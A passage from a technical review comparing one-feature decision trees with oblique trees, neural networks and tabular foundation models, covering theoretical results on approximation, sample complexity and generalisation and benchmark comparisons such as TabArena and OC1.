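Hardening a finished soft tree is disastrous here too. Imitation works much better with DAgger, which trains the tree on the states it reaches itself. The resulting tree beats the control tree with constant leaves on lane keeping and the figure-eight road, and on the figure-eight road it also slightly beats the network it copied. Losing performance at conversion is therefore a common risk of imitation, but not inevitable.

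In the lane-keeping results, most of the gap between the control tree and the soft tree seems to come from the control tree's constant leaves, which can only steer in jumps. With 16 leaves each, the soft tree scores 465 and the control tree with constant leaves scores 374. Letting each leaf use a formula with one feature raises the control tree's score to 438, and allowing two features raises it to 459, although every test still uses only one feature.

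One-feature tests can score higher on Lunar Lander than SYMPOL's −57. A control tree with 32 constant leaves, trained by Paleja and colleagues, reaches 192. The comparison is loose because they used a version of the task with continuous engine power and a different training algorithm.

Paleja and colleagues say their trees outperform ordinary networks by up to 33%. That figure comes from the multi-lane ring road and compares their best tree with the average of three networks, one of which had only 221 parameters and scored 646. Their best tree beats the medium network by about 3%.

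They also show that checking a control tree for safety takes time proportional to the number of tests times the number of features. An engineer might ask how far sensor readings can drift before the car accelerates beyond a limit. Each leaf covers a box of possible readings, so a program can measure the distance from the current reading to every box with a forbidden action and take the shortest distance. The published formula mistakenly measures the distance to a box by the feature that needs to move least. It should use the feature that needs to move most, because every feature has to be inside the box. The correction does not change the running time.

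### Few inputs, each with a meaning

All these tasks give the agent a short list of meaningful quantities. CartPole has four, Lunar Lander eight and lane keeping twelve. The single-lane ring road has 44, the position and velocity of each of 22 vehicles. A camera image has thousands of inputs, and a test of one pixel's brightness would mean little to a reader even if it worked. Another network could first condense the image into a few numbers, but Marton points out that the meaning of those numbers would keep changing while the tree learned thresholds for them.

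Marton also notes that the gradient can show that a test's current feature is a poor choice without showing which feature would be better, so training is partly trial and error. Another limit is that GradTree's matrices double in size with each level, which makes single trees deeper than about ten levels impractical. Marton suggests using SYMPOL to control traffic lights, with queue lengths and waiting times as inputs, but has not tested this.

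## What theory says about the cost and benefit of one-feature tests

Almost none of the experiments so far compares the same model with and without the restriction to one-feature tests. Mathematical results come closer to that comparison, because theorists can fix the true relationship in advance and work out how many tests, or how much data, each kind of model needs. The results depend heavily on whether the true boundary slants relative to the feature axes.

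### A slanted border and its staircase

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, take all values between 0 and 1 equally often, and the right answer is yes whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 1. One multi-feature test is exact. A tree of one-feature tests can cut the square into m vertical strips of equal width and compare x₂ with the best threshold in each. The true border drops by 1/m across a strip, so the best threshold is halfway down. It misclassifies two small triangles, each 1/(2m) wide and 1/(2m) high, with a combined area of 1/(4m²). Over all m strips, the error is

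m × 1/(4m²) = 1/(4m).

An error of 1% therefore requires 25 strips and 50 leaves, and an error of 0.1% requires 250 strips and 500 leaves. The paths stay short if the tree is balanced. With 25 strips, a path needs at most five tests to find the right strip and one more to compare x₂ with its threshold. With 250 strips, a path needs at most nine tests in total.

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of features. If the border is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1.5, the tree has to cut both x₁ and x₂ into intervals, which gives m² columns instead of m strips. With d features there are m^(d−1) columns. These are the numbers for an error of about 1% when the border runs through the centre of the cube and gives every feature the same weight:

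| Features | Intervals per feature | Columns | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 25 | 625 | about 1,100 |
| 4 | 27 | 19,683 | about 33,000 |
| 5 | 28 | 614,656 | about 980,000 |

A single multi-feature test is exact in every row. The counts are this high partly because each box has its own answer. A model that adds up the results of one-feature tests needs far fewer tests. With five features, it can replace each value with the midpoint of its interval, add the five midpoints and check whether the total exceeds 2.5. This takes 27 thresholds per feature, or 135 in all, and produces exactly the same border as the 980,000 boxes.

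Differentiable logic networks and LEURN can both add up tests in this way. If the weights between LEURN's layers are zero, its thresholds are the same for every input, and the output layer adds up the test results. The equivalent decision tree is still enormous, but the network has only a few hundred trainable parameters.

### What separate leaves cost in data

More boxes also mean fewer training cases in each. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, prove how much this costs when the outcome is a sum of separate effects of s features, plus noise. Their trees use one-feature tests and predict the average outcome in each leaf, with one sample for choosing the tests and another for computing the averages. The expected squared error of such a tree is at least

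variance of the true outcome within the boxes + (number of boxes × noise variance) / (2 × number of training cases).

Smaller boxes reduce the first term and increase the second. Suppose there are ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, an outcome equal to their sum, and 10,000 training cases. Before any test, the true outcome has a variance of 0.83. Cutting every feature in half gives 1,024 boxes, and the variance within them is still 0.21. Cutting every feature into thirds would reduce it to 0.09 but require 59,049 boxes, about six for every training case. Linear regression estimates only 11 numbers from the same data. With a noise variance of 0.01, the level in Tan and colleagues' simulations, its error would be about 0.00001.

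As the number of training cases n grows, the error of these trees shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(s+2)). At that rate, halving the error takes 64 times as much data with ten relevant features (s = 10) and 2,048 times as much with 20. This limit holds even if someone chooses the tests with full knowledge of the true relationship, so Tan and colleagues attribute it to the separate averages rather than to greedy growth. In their simulations, CART's error fell at close to this slow rate. Random forests' error fell markedly faster, though still more slowly than the best possible method's.

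Deep Neural Decision Trees and single GradTrees also learn a separate prediction for every leaf, so they should have the same problem, although the proof does not cover how they are trained. LEURN and the logic networks share weights between boxes, so the bound does not apply to them.

*Statistical Advantages of Oblique Randomized Decision Trees and Forests* (O'Reilly, 2024) isolates the effect of the tests' direction in Mondrian trees, which place their cuts at random without looking at the outcomes. If the outcome is a weighted sum of d features with nonzero weights, the error of one-feature Mondrian trees cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of training examples, however the trees divide their cuts among the features. Mondrian trees whose cuts line up with the weighted sum reach n^(−2/3). At these rates, halving the error with ten features takes 64 times as much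 data for one-feature trees and 2.8 times as much for the aligned trees.

But the cuts have to line up closely with the right direction, and more closely as the data grow. O'Reilly leaves open how to find that direction. If the outcome depends on only a few of the original features, one-feature trees that concentrate their cuts on those features also reach a fast rate, so slanted cuts have no such advantage.

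### The search for a slanted test

A tree-growing program can try every one-feature test. With n training cases and d features, at most n × d such tests divide the cases differently. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg (1994) point out in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* that the limit for multi-feature tests is 2^d × C(n, d), where C(n, d) is the number of ways to pick d of the n cases. For 1,000 cases and ten features, the limits are 10,000 one-feature tests and about 3 × 10²⁶ multi-feature tests. Finding the multi-feature test with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

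Murthy and colleagues wrote a program, OC1, that starts from the best one-feature test, adjusts the weights step by step and makes random jumps when it gets stuck. They also ran it with one-feature tests only. The two versions share their scoring rule and their pruning, so this is close to a controlled comparison:

| Dataset | Accuracy, multi-feature (%) | Accuracy, one-feature (%) | Leaves, multi-feature | Leaves, one-feature |
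|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright stars and galaxies | 98.9 | 98.1 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Dim stars and galaxies | 95.0 | 94.0 | 13.0 | 29.3 |
| Breast cancer | 96.2 | 94.5 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Iris flowers | 94.7 | 92.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Boston house prices | 82.4 | 81.8 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Diabetes | 74.4 | 73.8 | 5.4 | 11.4 |

Restricting tests to one feature lowers accuracy by 1.1 points on average and roughly doubles the number of leaves on three of the tables. Other design choices can outweigh this loss in accuracy. C4.5, another program that uses one-feature tests, beat the multi-feature version of OC1 on iris flowers (95.1%) and house prices (83.2%).

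On one artificial dataset, the accuracy and size of trees with multi-feature tests depended greatly on how the program searched for the weights. The dataset has ten features, and the classes differ by whether the first five add up to less than the last five, so a single multi-feature test can separate them exactly. OC1 reached 97.2% accuracy with 14 leaves, but only 89.8% with 67 leaves when it made no random jumps or restarts. LMDT, an older program that fits the weights differently, reached 99.7% with about two leaves.

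Cattaneo, Chandak and Klusowski (2022) prove in *Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries* that greedily grown multi-feature trees can predict about as accurately as neural networks on a broad class of problems. They allow the search for each test to be imperfect, and measure how often it finds one nearly as good as the best.

Multi-feature tests can also guide a greedy search where one-feature tests cannot. *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits* (2025) includes an example in which the outcome depends on whether an odd or even number of yes-or-no features are true. With two such features, coded 0 and 1, knowing either one alone leaves both outcomes equally likely, so every one-feature test looks useless at the root. The test "sum above 0.5" separates the cases with two zeros, whose outcome is certain. One-feature tests could still represent this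 relationship exactly with four boxes, so the problem is greedy growth, as in the Titanic example.

### Irrelevant features and rotation

When only a few features matter, the restriction can reduce the amount of training data needed. The main theorem here concerns rotationally invariant learners, whose predictions stay the same when the training data and the new case are all rotated in the same way. According to Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, ordinary networks trained by gradient descent have this property if their random initial weights favour no direction. Trees of one-feature tests do not have it.

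Ng proved that every learner in this group does badly on some very easy problem, where the right answer depends only on whether one feature is above a threshold. For any ε under 1/8, getting the error rate below ε with more than 99% probability still takes a number of training cases at least proportional to n/ε, where n is now the total number of features. Doubling the number of irrelevant features roughly doubles the data the learner needs.

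A learner that treats all directions alike needs as much data to learn a border that lines up with an axis as to learn a slanted one. If it could learn "debt above 25" from a handful of cases, it could learn that border rotated to any slant from the same number. But learning an arbitrary slanted border takes data in proportion to the number of features.

A learner that chooses single features has far fewer possibilities to rule out than one that can combine them. Suppose one feature out of 1,000 separates yes from no perfectly, and there are 20 training cases, ten of each. The chance that some threshold on a given irrelevant feature also separates them perfectly is 2 in 184,756, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the 999 irrelevant features is about 1%. Each further case roughly doubles the number of irrelevant features the learner can rule out, so the number of cases it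 needs to find the right feature grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant ones. Placing the threshold precisely takes more cases, but the number needed for that does not depend on the irrelevant features.

The same difference appears in the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which a kind of test can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. A higher VC dimension generally means that a learner needs more data. In *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*, Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022) showed that the VC dimension of a one-feature test on ℓ numerical features is exactly the largest whole number v with C(v, ⌊v/2⌋) ≤ 2ℓ. For a multi-feature test, the VC dimension is ℓ + 1.

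| Features | One-feature test | Multi-feature test |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 23 | 1,000,001 |

With 14 features, as in the Adult census table, the difference is modest. With thousands of columns and few rows it is huge.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and many networks in use don't strictly meet its conditions. The Adam optimiser, for example, uses a separate step size for each weight, which makes training sensitive to rotation. Models without one-feature tests can also avoid the theorem's worst case. Ng's experiments used logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of all features, with two different penalties on large weights. The L1 penalty, on the weights' absolute values, pushes most of them to exactly zero, while the L2 penalty, on their squares, only shrinks them. With 100 training cases and 1,000 features, only one of them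 relevant, the L1 version still had a low error, while the L2 version's error approached 50%. Ng proved that the amount of training data the L1 version needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

Selecting a few features seems to reduce the amount of data needed more than the form of the test does. CART and GradTree make that selection at every node, but LEURN does not. LEURN is sensitive to rotation, as the rotated crescents showed, so Ng's theorem does not apply to it. It may still handle irrelevant features poorly, because its training does not push their weights to exactly zero.

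### Counting the possible trees

Another argument for simple trees is that there are few of them. A tree with three levels of tests has seven tests and eight leaves, each leaf predicting yes or no. With 14 features and 100 candidate thresholds for each, fixed before training, every test has 1,400 options, so there are at most 1,400⁷ × 2⁸ such trees, or about 2.7 × 10²⁴.

For any one tree chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the error on new cases is much higher than on the training cases. Adding up these chances over all the trees gives a guarantee for whichever tree the training selects. With N training cases and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

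test error − training error ≤ √[ (ln(number of trees) + ln(1/δ)) / (2N) ].

With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the bound is √[(56.3 + 3.0) / 20,000] = 0.054, so the error on new cases exceeds the training error by at most about 5.4 percentage points.

The formula depends on how many trees are possible, not on what their tests look like. Trees built from 1,400 slanted tests fixed before training would have the same limit of 5.4 points. One-feature tests help only because there are fewer of them to choose from. If each test instead had 14 weights and a constant, with 100 possible values for each, the limit would rise to 15.7 points.

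The result for small trees also doesn't apply directly to LEURN. The two-layer LEURN with 14 features has 268 million cells, but it cannot set each cell's answer freely, because all its thresholds and predictions come from 253 learned numbers. If it could, the formula would give a limit of about 9,600 percentage points, which is meaningless. If each of the 253 numbers could take 100 values, the limit would be 24 points. Mixing the features first with a learned 14 × 14 matrix would add 196 numbers and raise the limit to 32 points. These are upper limits, so they don't show that the mixed version would generalise worse.

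Leboeuf and colleagues do not require the thresholds to be fixed in advance. They show that the VC dimension of a tree with L leaves, which tests one of ℓ features at each node, grows no faster than L × log(Lℓ), so extra leaves increase it far more than extra features do. Such bounds are too loose to predict a tree's error, but they can help to choose its size. A pruning method based on them did better than CART's standard pruning in tests on 25 datasets.

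### Jumps, corners and shallow networks

Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, analyses how hard it is for an ordinary network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units to approximate a tree of one-feature tests. The target function is 1 inside a box, or a group of boxes, and 0 outside.

Kumar measures difficulty by Radon total variation. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* that this is essentially the smallest total weight size such a network needs to approximate a function arbitrarily closely, if it can have any number of units. The measure is relevant to generalisation because training often keeps weights small, and in very large networks small weights seem to limit overfitting more than the number of units does.

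With one feature, the measure is the function's total change in slope, counting increases and decreases alike. Suppose a soft version of "debt above 25" rises in a straight line from 0 at 24.5 to 1 at 25.5. Its slope changes by 1 at the bottom of the ramp and by 1 again at the top, so the measure is 2. A ramp only 0.1 wide is ten times as steep, so its measure is 20, and the measure goes to infinity as the ramp approaches a hard step. With several features, we add up the function's values over every flat slice, in every direction, and measure how abruptly the totals change as the slice moves.

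Kumar's main results for more than one feature are:

| Function | Radon total variation |
|---|---|
| Hard tree | infinite |
| Every step replaced by a ramp | infinite if the tests use at least two features |
| Every step replaced by a sigmoid | infinite if the path has at least two tests |
| Whole tree blurred with a bell curve (Gaussian smoothing) | finite, with an upper limit that grows exponentially with the number of features |
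| Smooth score that equals 1 inside a box and less outside | finite |

The measure is infinite for a hard tree because the tree's output jumps. A ramp has no jumps, but its measure is infinite because it has kinks in different directions that meet at the corners of the box. (Kumar's proof treats the product of several ramps as piecewise linear. The product is curved where two ramps overlap, so the proof has a gap, although the conclusion appears to hold.) The infinite result for sigmoids covers paths that test each feature at most once, which leaves every cell open on one side, with borders that extend to infinity. If the path sets both a lower and an upper limit on every feature, the softened box is smooth and decays quickly in every direction, so its measure is finite by a theorem of Ongie and colleagues.

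For Gaussian smoothing with a blur of width σ, Kumar's upper limit is proportional to √d × (3.84/σ)^d times the volume of the boxes. This can't be quite right, because an interval of length 0.1 with a blur of 0.01 has a measure of about 160, but the formula gives a limit of 46. One power of σ seems to be missing, though the limit would still grow exponentially with d if it were restored. An upper limit also doesn't show that the measure has to grow that fast.

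The last row of the table concerns a network that only has to make the right decision. The score "debt minus 25" is a straight line, which a network can represent very easily, and cutting it at zero gives the same answers as the hard test. Kumar constructs a similar score for a box, equal to 1 inside and falling off exponentially outside, so a case scores at least 1 exactly when it is in the box. A bank could use such a score to approve or reject loans. If it also needs a probability of repayment, the score's values must be right too, and making them sharper steeply raises Kumar's limit on the measure. For evenly spread data, halving the score's average error near the border can multiply the limit by up to 2^d, or 32 with five features.

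The exact recovery is also fragile because the cut is at the score's highest value, 1. A network that approximates the score will output values slightly below 1 in parts of the box and reject cases there. Lowering the cut a little fixes this but admits some cases just outside the box.

Kumar's experiments illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it well. In one experiment, networks with 8 to 256 hidden units learned a five-feature box from 80,000 points. Kumar approximated the measure by half the sum of the squared weights, which rose from 24 to 375 as the networks grew. This is an upper limit on the true measure, since another network might compute the same function with smaller weights. Moving the output cut after training made the predicted region overlap better with the true box, but the default cut was 0. The networks had learned to output 1 inside the box and 0 outside, so 0.5 would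 have been the natural choice.

In the other experiment, Kumar recorded the size of the weights when the average squared error on a ten-feature box first fell below 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 or 0.40. About half the points were in the box, so always predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25. Only the 0.20 target requires a network to learn much about the box.

These results all concern networks with one hidden layer. Ongie and colleagues found a function of two features that has an infinite measure with one hidden layer but needs only small weights with two hidden layers. A second hidden layer can therefore make the measure finite for some functions, but not for a hard tree, because a ReLU network of any depth is continuous and a hard tree jumps at its thresholds. LEURN, GradTree and the other designs with hard tests have these jumps built in, so they don't need large weights to produce them.

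The measure also stays the same under rotation, so a box with slanted sides is exactly as hard for a shallow network to approximate as an upright one. Kumar's results therefore describe how hard it is for an ordinary network to approximate jumps and corners, and they give no reason to prefer one-feature tests to multi-feature ones.

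## Accuracy compared across methods and datasets

In theory, one-feature tests improve accuracy when the outcome changes at thresholds on a few columns and reduce it when the outcome follows a weighted sum of many columns. Large benchmarks usually can't show which case is more common in real tables, because they compare whole models that differ in much more than whether each test uses one feature or several.

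### The tests of 2022

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, found that ensembles of trees that split on one feature at a time were the best models for medium-sized tables. They compared random forests, gradient boosting and XGBoost with four neural networks on 45 datasets, using at most 10,000 training rows per dataset. They removed missing values and reduced every classification problem to two equally common classes. For each model, they tried about 400 random hyperparameter settings per dataset. The tree ensembles led regardless of how many settings were tried, both with and without categorical columns. The gap usually shrank on the few datasets with enough rows to train on 50,000.

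They then altered the data to find out why. They first smoothed the outcomes in the training data, replacing each row's outcome with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. If repayment drops sharply once debt passes 25, smoothing turns the drop into a gentle slope. Even light smoothing made the tree ensembles markedly less accurate on test rows, while the networks' accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the networks had not been learning the sharp changes. In one example using two features from an electricity dataset, a random forest picked up irregular changes over time and reached 85% accuracy, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

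The second alteration changed the number of uninformative features. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the less important half of the features, so many features in a typical table seem to add little to prediction. Removing them narrowed the gap between ordinary networks and trees, and adding features made of random numbers widened it. The FT-Transformer, a network that first converts each feature separately into a list of numbers and then mixes these lists, suffered less from uninformative features than ordinary networks did.

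Finally, they applied random rotations to the data. This reversed the ranking and put the networks ahead of the trees.

Only the rotation experiment gives direct evidence about the direction of the tests. A hard threshold on a mixture of features can follow a sharp drop as well as one on a single feature can, so the smoothing result is evidence for hard thresholds. The results with noise columns favour models that can ignore features, and the FT-Transformer suggests that a network can do this without one-feature tests. After a rotation, every test in a tree applies a threshold to a random mixture of the original columns, and the trees did worse. The original columns are therefore better directions than random ones. They may not be better than learned mixtures, because a tree that can mix features can also learn to use only one.

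### Who leads now

The 2022 ranking no longer holds. The main current benchmark is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), whose maintainers keep updating its leaderboard. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting the others for reasons such as duplication, leaked answers or not being real prediction tasks. The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points, and a 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91% of comparisons.

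Tabular foundation models now lead. Such a network trains once, usually on a very large number of artificial tables. To predict on a new table, it reads the labelled rows as context and outputs predictions for the other rows, without any further training. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the ratings from late October 2026:

| Model | Kind of model | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 |
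| LimiX-2 | foundation model | 1,948 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | network trained on each table | 1,476 |
| TabM, tuned and ensembled | network trained on each table | 1,422 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | boosted one-feature trees | 1,411 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | boosted one-feature trees | 1,400 |

At these ratings, Kumo-Tabular should beat LightGBM in about 96% of comparisons. Elo counts wins but ignores their size. On average, the best method on each dataset had an error 17% lower than LightGBM's and 4% lower than Kumo-Tabular's. *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI, 2026), a company report on a model that ranked fourth, lists a newer version of LimiX-2 in first place by 16 November, with an Elo rating of 1,998.

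Companies build many of these models, but university researchers have also found that they outperform boosted trees. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested eight foundation models on 171 classification datasets. After they replaced half the layers of one model, TabFM, with a linear map, it still outperformed tuned boosted trees.

None of the networks described so far, from LEURN to NeuRules, appears among TabArena's 16 original models, in the top 35 entries of the October ranking, or among the 41 methods on BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets. It is therefore uncertain how far they are behind the current leaders. The most similar model among the original 16 is the explainable boosting machine, which uses boosted trees to learn a separate function for each feature and for some pairs of features, then adds up their outputs.

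The foundation models combine features freely, but some were trained on tables with many one-feature thresholds. According to Neuralk-AI, the artificial tables used to train TabICL include relationships generated by tree ensembles, in which the outcome jumps at thresholds on single columns. Training data can therefore bias a network toward such thresholds without any restriction on its structure.

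Some of the weaknesses from 2022 have also lessened. Neuralk-AI tested ten foundation models on artificial tables, and none lost more than 4.3% of its accuracy when 500 columns of noise were added. In another test, where the outcome switched back and forth rapidly along a single feature, the company's Seldon model reached 91.7%, close to the best possible 94.5%. An older model, TabICLv2, did no better than chance. Neuralk-AI did not run tree-based models on these tables, so the results show only that some networks can now learn such patterns.

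### One tree or many

Unlike the leading models, a small decision tree is a single tree, and each of its tests is a hard step on one feature. Any of these differences could explain a low score.

A comparison from August 2026 helps to separate them. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, tested thirteen interpretable methods on 30 datasets with up to 64 features and 19,000 rows, along with two tree ensembles and a neural network. They kept a fifth of the rows for testing and another fifth for calibration, so each method learned from 60% of the data. These are some of the average scores:

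| Method | Form | Accuracy (%) | Leaves or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | many trees | 86.6 | – |
| Gradient boosting | many trees | 85.6 | – |
| Neural network | mixes features | 84.7 | – |
| FERL, large version | one tree with soft tests | 83.2 | 143 |
| Logistic regression | one weighted sum | 81.1 | – |
| FIGS | sum of a few small trees | 80.6 | 28 |
| CART | one tree with hard tests | 79.8 | 175 |
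| NeuRules | rule list | 79.3 | 19 |
| FERL, compact version | one tree with soft tests | 77.8 | 6 |

The random forest beats CART by 6.9 points, although both use hard one-feature tests, so the gap must come from combining many trees. FIGS suggests the same on a smaller scale. It adds up the outputs of a few trees and slightly outperforms CART with about a sixth as many leaves. This fits the theoretical result that a model that adds up one-feature tests can need far fewer tests than one that gives every box its own answer.

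FERL, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's own method, is the best rule learner in the comparison, but it is 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the random forest and 2.4 points less accurate than gradient boosting. The large FERL tree misclassifies 16.8% of cases, while the random forest misclassifies 13.4%, a fifth fewer.

FERL also shows that soft tests and ensembles partly do the same job. To place a threshold, the program draws many random samples of the training rows, finds the best cut in each and takes the median. It then softens the test according to how much the cuts varied. Suppose the median cut for debt is 25 and the program softens the test by 2 on either side. A case with debt x then belongs to the "low debt" branch with weight

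(25 + 2 − x) / (2 × 2),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A debt of 24 gets a weight of 0.75. Averaging many hard tests with thresholds spread evenly between 23 and 27 would give exactly the same weight, because three quarters of those thresholds lie above 24. A soft test of this kind is in effect a small ensemble inside a single node.

This may be why FERL beats CART by 3.5 points while using fewer leaves and keeping one-feature tests. But FERL also chooses its thresholds differently and combines evidence from several leaves, so the gain can't be attributed to softness alone.

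Boosted trees and forests keep the one-feature tests but give up the single readable tree, as Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out. Their scores show that much of a single tree's deficit has nothing to do with the restriction to one feature. (Seet and colleagues also write that boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, which is out of date.)

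However, the restriction may reduce a random forest's accuracy even when the forest beats a neural network, since a forest that could also learn mixtures of features might do better. On TabArena, RealMLP is a fairer comparison for LightGBM than a foundation model is, because it mixes features but has no pretraining. RealMLP's 65-point lead over LightGBM is modest, equivalent to winning 59% of comparisons, and the two models also differ in almost every other way.

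### The experiment that would isolate one-feature tests

A controlled comparison like the one suggested for LEURN could also separate these three effects. One program would build trees in eight versions, covering every combination of one-feature or learned multi-feature tests, single trees or ensembles, and hard or soft steps. All eight would use the same datasets, random splits, number of leaves per tree and number of tuning trials. Comparing one-feature and multi-feature versions that are otherwise identical would show how much the restriction lowers or raises accuracy, and whether that effect changes in ensembles or with soft steps.

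GRANDE would be a convenient starting point for testing the restriction, because removing the hardmax that picks one feature at each node would turn its tests into multi-feature tests. A third version with fixed random mixtures of features would show whether any change comes from learning good directions or just from no longer using the original columns. The datasets should include some with many columns and few rows, where the restriction should in theory help most.

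Two existing studies cover parts of this design. The OC1 experiments compared trees with and without the one-feature restriction, but only single trees on six small datasets. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested ensembles on rotated data, but used only random rotations. Neither TabArena nor the comparison of thirteen methods includes a pair of models that differ only in the restriction.

### How rankings change

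Small differences between models often depend on how much tuning each one gets. The classification ratings on BeyondArena, which Cheng and colleagues reproduce, show this for an ordinary network with carefully chosen settings and an ensemble of one-feature trees:

| | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (mixes features) | 1,026 | 1,146 | 1,206 |
| CatBoost (one-feature tests) | 1,119 | 1,158 | 1,169 |

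CatBoost leads by 93 points with default settings and by 12 after tuning, but RealMLP leads by 38 once each method can average the predictions of several settings. A researcher could therefore support either conclusion about mixing features, depending on the column chosen. Similarly, in the first TabArena ranking, CatBoost came first with ordinary tuning but fourth after ensembling, behind TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP.

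Ensembling is a problem for networks that aim to be readable. TabArena normally trains eight copies of a model on different parts of the data and averages their predictions, even with default settings. Under these rules, a GradTree would become eight trees, and explaining one prediction would mean reading eight paths. The protocol sensibly measures the best accuracy a method can reach, but for these designs that is not the accuracy of the single model a person would read.

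The choice of datasets also affects these comparisons. In a 2021 result discussed by Grinsztajn and colleagues, ordinary networks with well-chosen regularisation competed with XGBoost, but datasets derived from games, where fixed rules determine the outcome, contributed substantially to that success. According to the survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), the advantages of deep networks sometimes shrink as the number of test datasets grows. Foundation models may benefit from a similar selection. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced BeyondArena, argues that standard benchmarks mostly cover tasks where these models already excel. BeyondArena adds tables in which the test rows come from a later time or from different groups, such as new patients, and foundation models lead on those too.

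Developers who assemble their own benchmark can get a more flattering ranking, even if they don't mean to mislead. Neuralk-AI's Seldon beats Kumo-Tabular in 35% to 38% of comparisons on TabArena and BeyondArena, but on 54% of the datasets in the company's own collection.

The choice of measure can change how methods compare. NeuRules was 7.7 points behind CART on macro F1 in an earlier comparison by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, but it is only 0.5 points behind on plain accuracy in the comparison of thirteen methods. The datasets also differ, but NeuRules discourages rules that cover few cases, so one would expect it to do worse on macro F1, which emphasises rare classes.

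Copying scores from other papers adds a further source of error. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) introduced XNNTAB, a network that attaches readable rules to its internal features. They compared its accuracy with scores from other researchers' papers, and they state that the training procedures differ. On a dataset of hand gestures, XNNTAB scores 0.665 and the best rival 0.655. XNNTAB's score is an average over five splits of the data, while the rival's comes from repeated runs on one split, with a standard deviation of 0.144. The difference of 0.010 is therefore very weak evidence that XNNTAB is more accurate. Aytekin's ranking of LEURN above XGBoost also depended on a copied score.

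Erickson and colleagues found that some datasets with the same name and source had different features, or even different outcomes to predict, in different benchmarks. They concluded that comparing a dataset's scores across benchmarks was often invalid.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people often assume, without checking, that interpretable models are less accurate. She wrote that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables with meaningful columns, once the data is carefully prepared. For example, a short list of rules about age and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. Rudin also argued that if many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. An analyst who can read a model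 can also find and fix mistakes in the data, which may make the final model more accurate than an unreadable one.

Benchmarks are poorly suited to testing parts of Rudin's argument. Grinsztajn and colleagues left out every dataset on which logistic regression came within 5% of both a neural network and boosted trees, because a close score may mean that there is little left to learn. But those datasets would support Rudin, so the benchmark cannot show how common they are. TabArena tests models on the columns as they are. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that creating better features could change the ranking, and Rudin expects readable models to help people create them. For example, a person reading the trees in the GradTree comparison might have noticed the leaked labels from the oddly precise cuts.

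Elhadri and colleagues' own runs on seven datasets allow a more direct check. The table compares the better of two readable models, logistic regression and a single decision tree, with the best of XGBoost, a random forest and an ordinary network. The scores are macro F1:

| Dataset | Best readable model | Best other model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.701 (logistic regression) | 0.716 | 0.015 |
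| Bank customers leaving | 0.735 (tree) | 0.751 | 0.016 |
| Adult census | 0.787 (tree) | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 0.921 (logistic regression) | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.932 (tree) | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Forest cover | 0.844 (tree) | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Hand gestures | 0.448 (tree) | 0.638 | 0.190 |

The readable models are never ahead, but the gap in accuracy varies more than tenfold. It is smallest on the credit, bank customer and census data, whose columns describe people in everyday terms, as Rudin would expect. It is largest on the gesture data, whose columns are 32 numerical measurements of movement. The gap also depends on which readable model is used. On the credit data, logistic regression is 0.056 ahead of the single tree, so testing only the tree would greatly overestimate the accuracy lost to readability.

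Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, report a small loss of accuracy for a different kind of readable prediction, in which each new case gets its own weighted sum of features. Their method first fits one weighted sum to a foundation model's predictions for the whole table, then uses the foundation model to find similar training rows and fits a correction to them. Over 386 evaluations, it was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, the foundation model behind it, and it beat CatBoost in 266. A reader can check the arithmetic of every prediction, but not how the foundation model determines which rows count as similar. The method uses no threshold tests, so its results are not evidence about one-feature trees.

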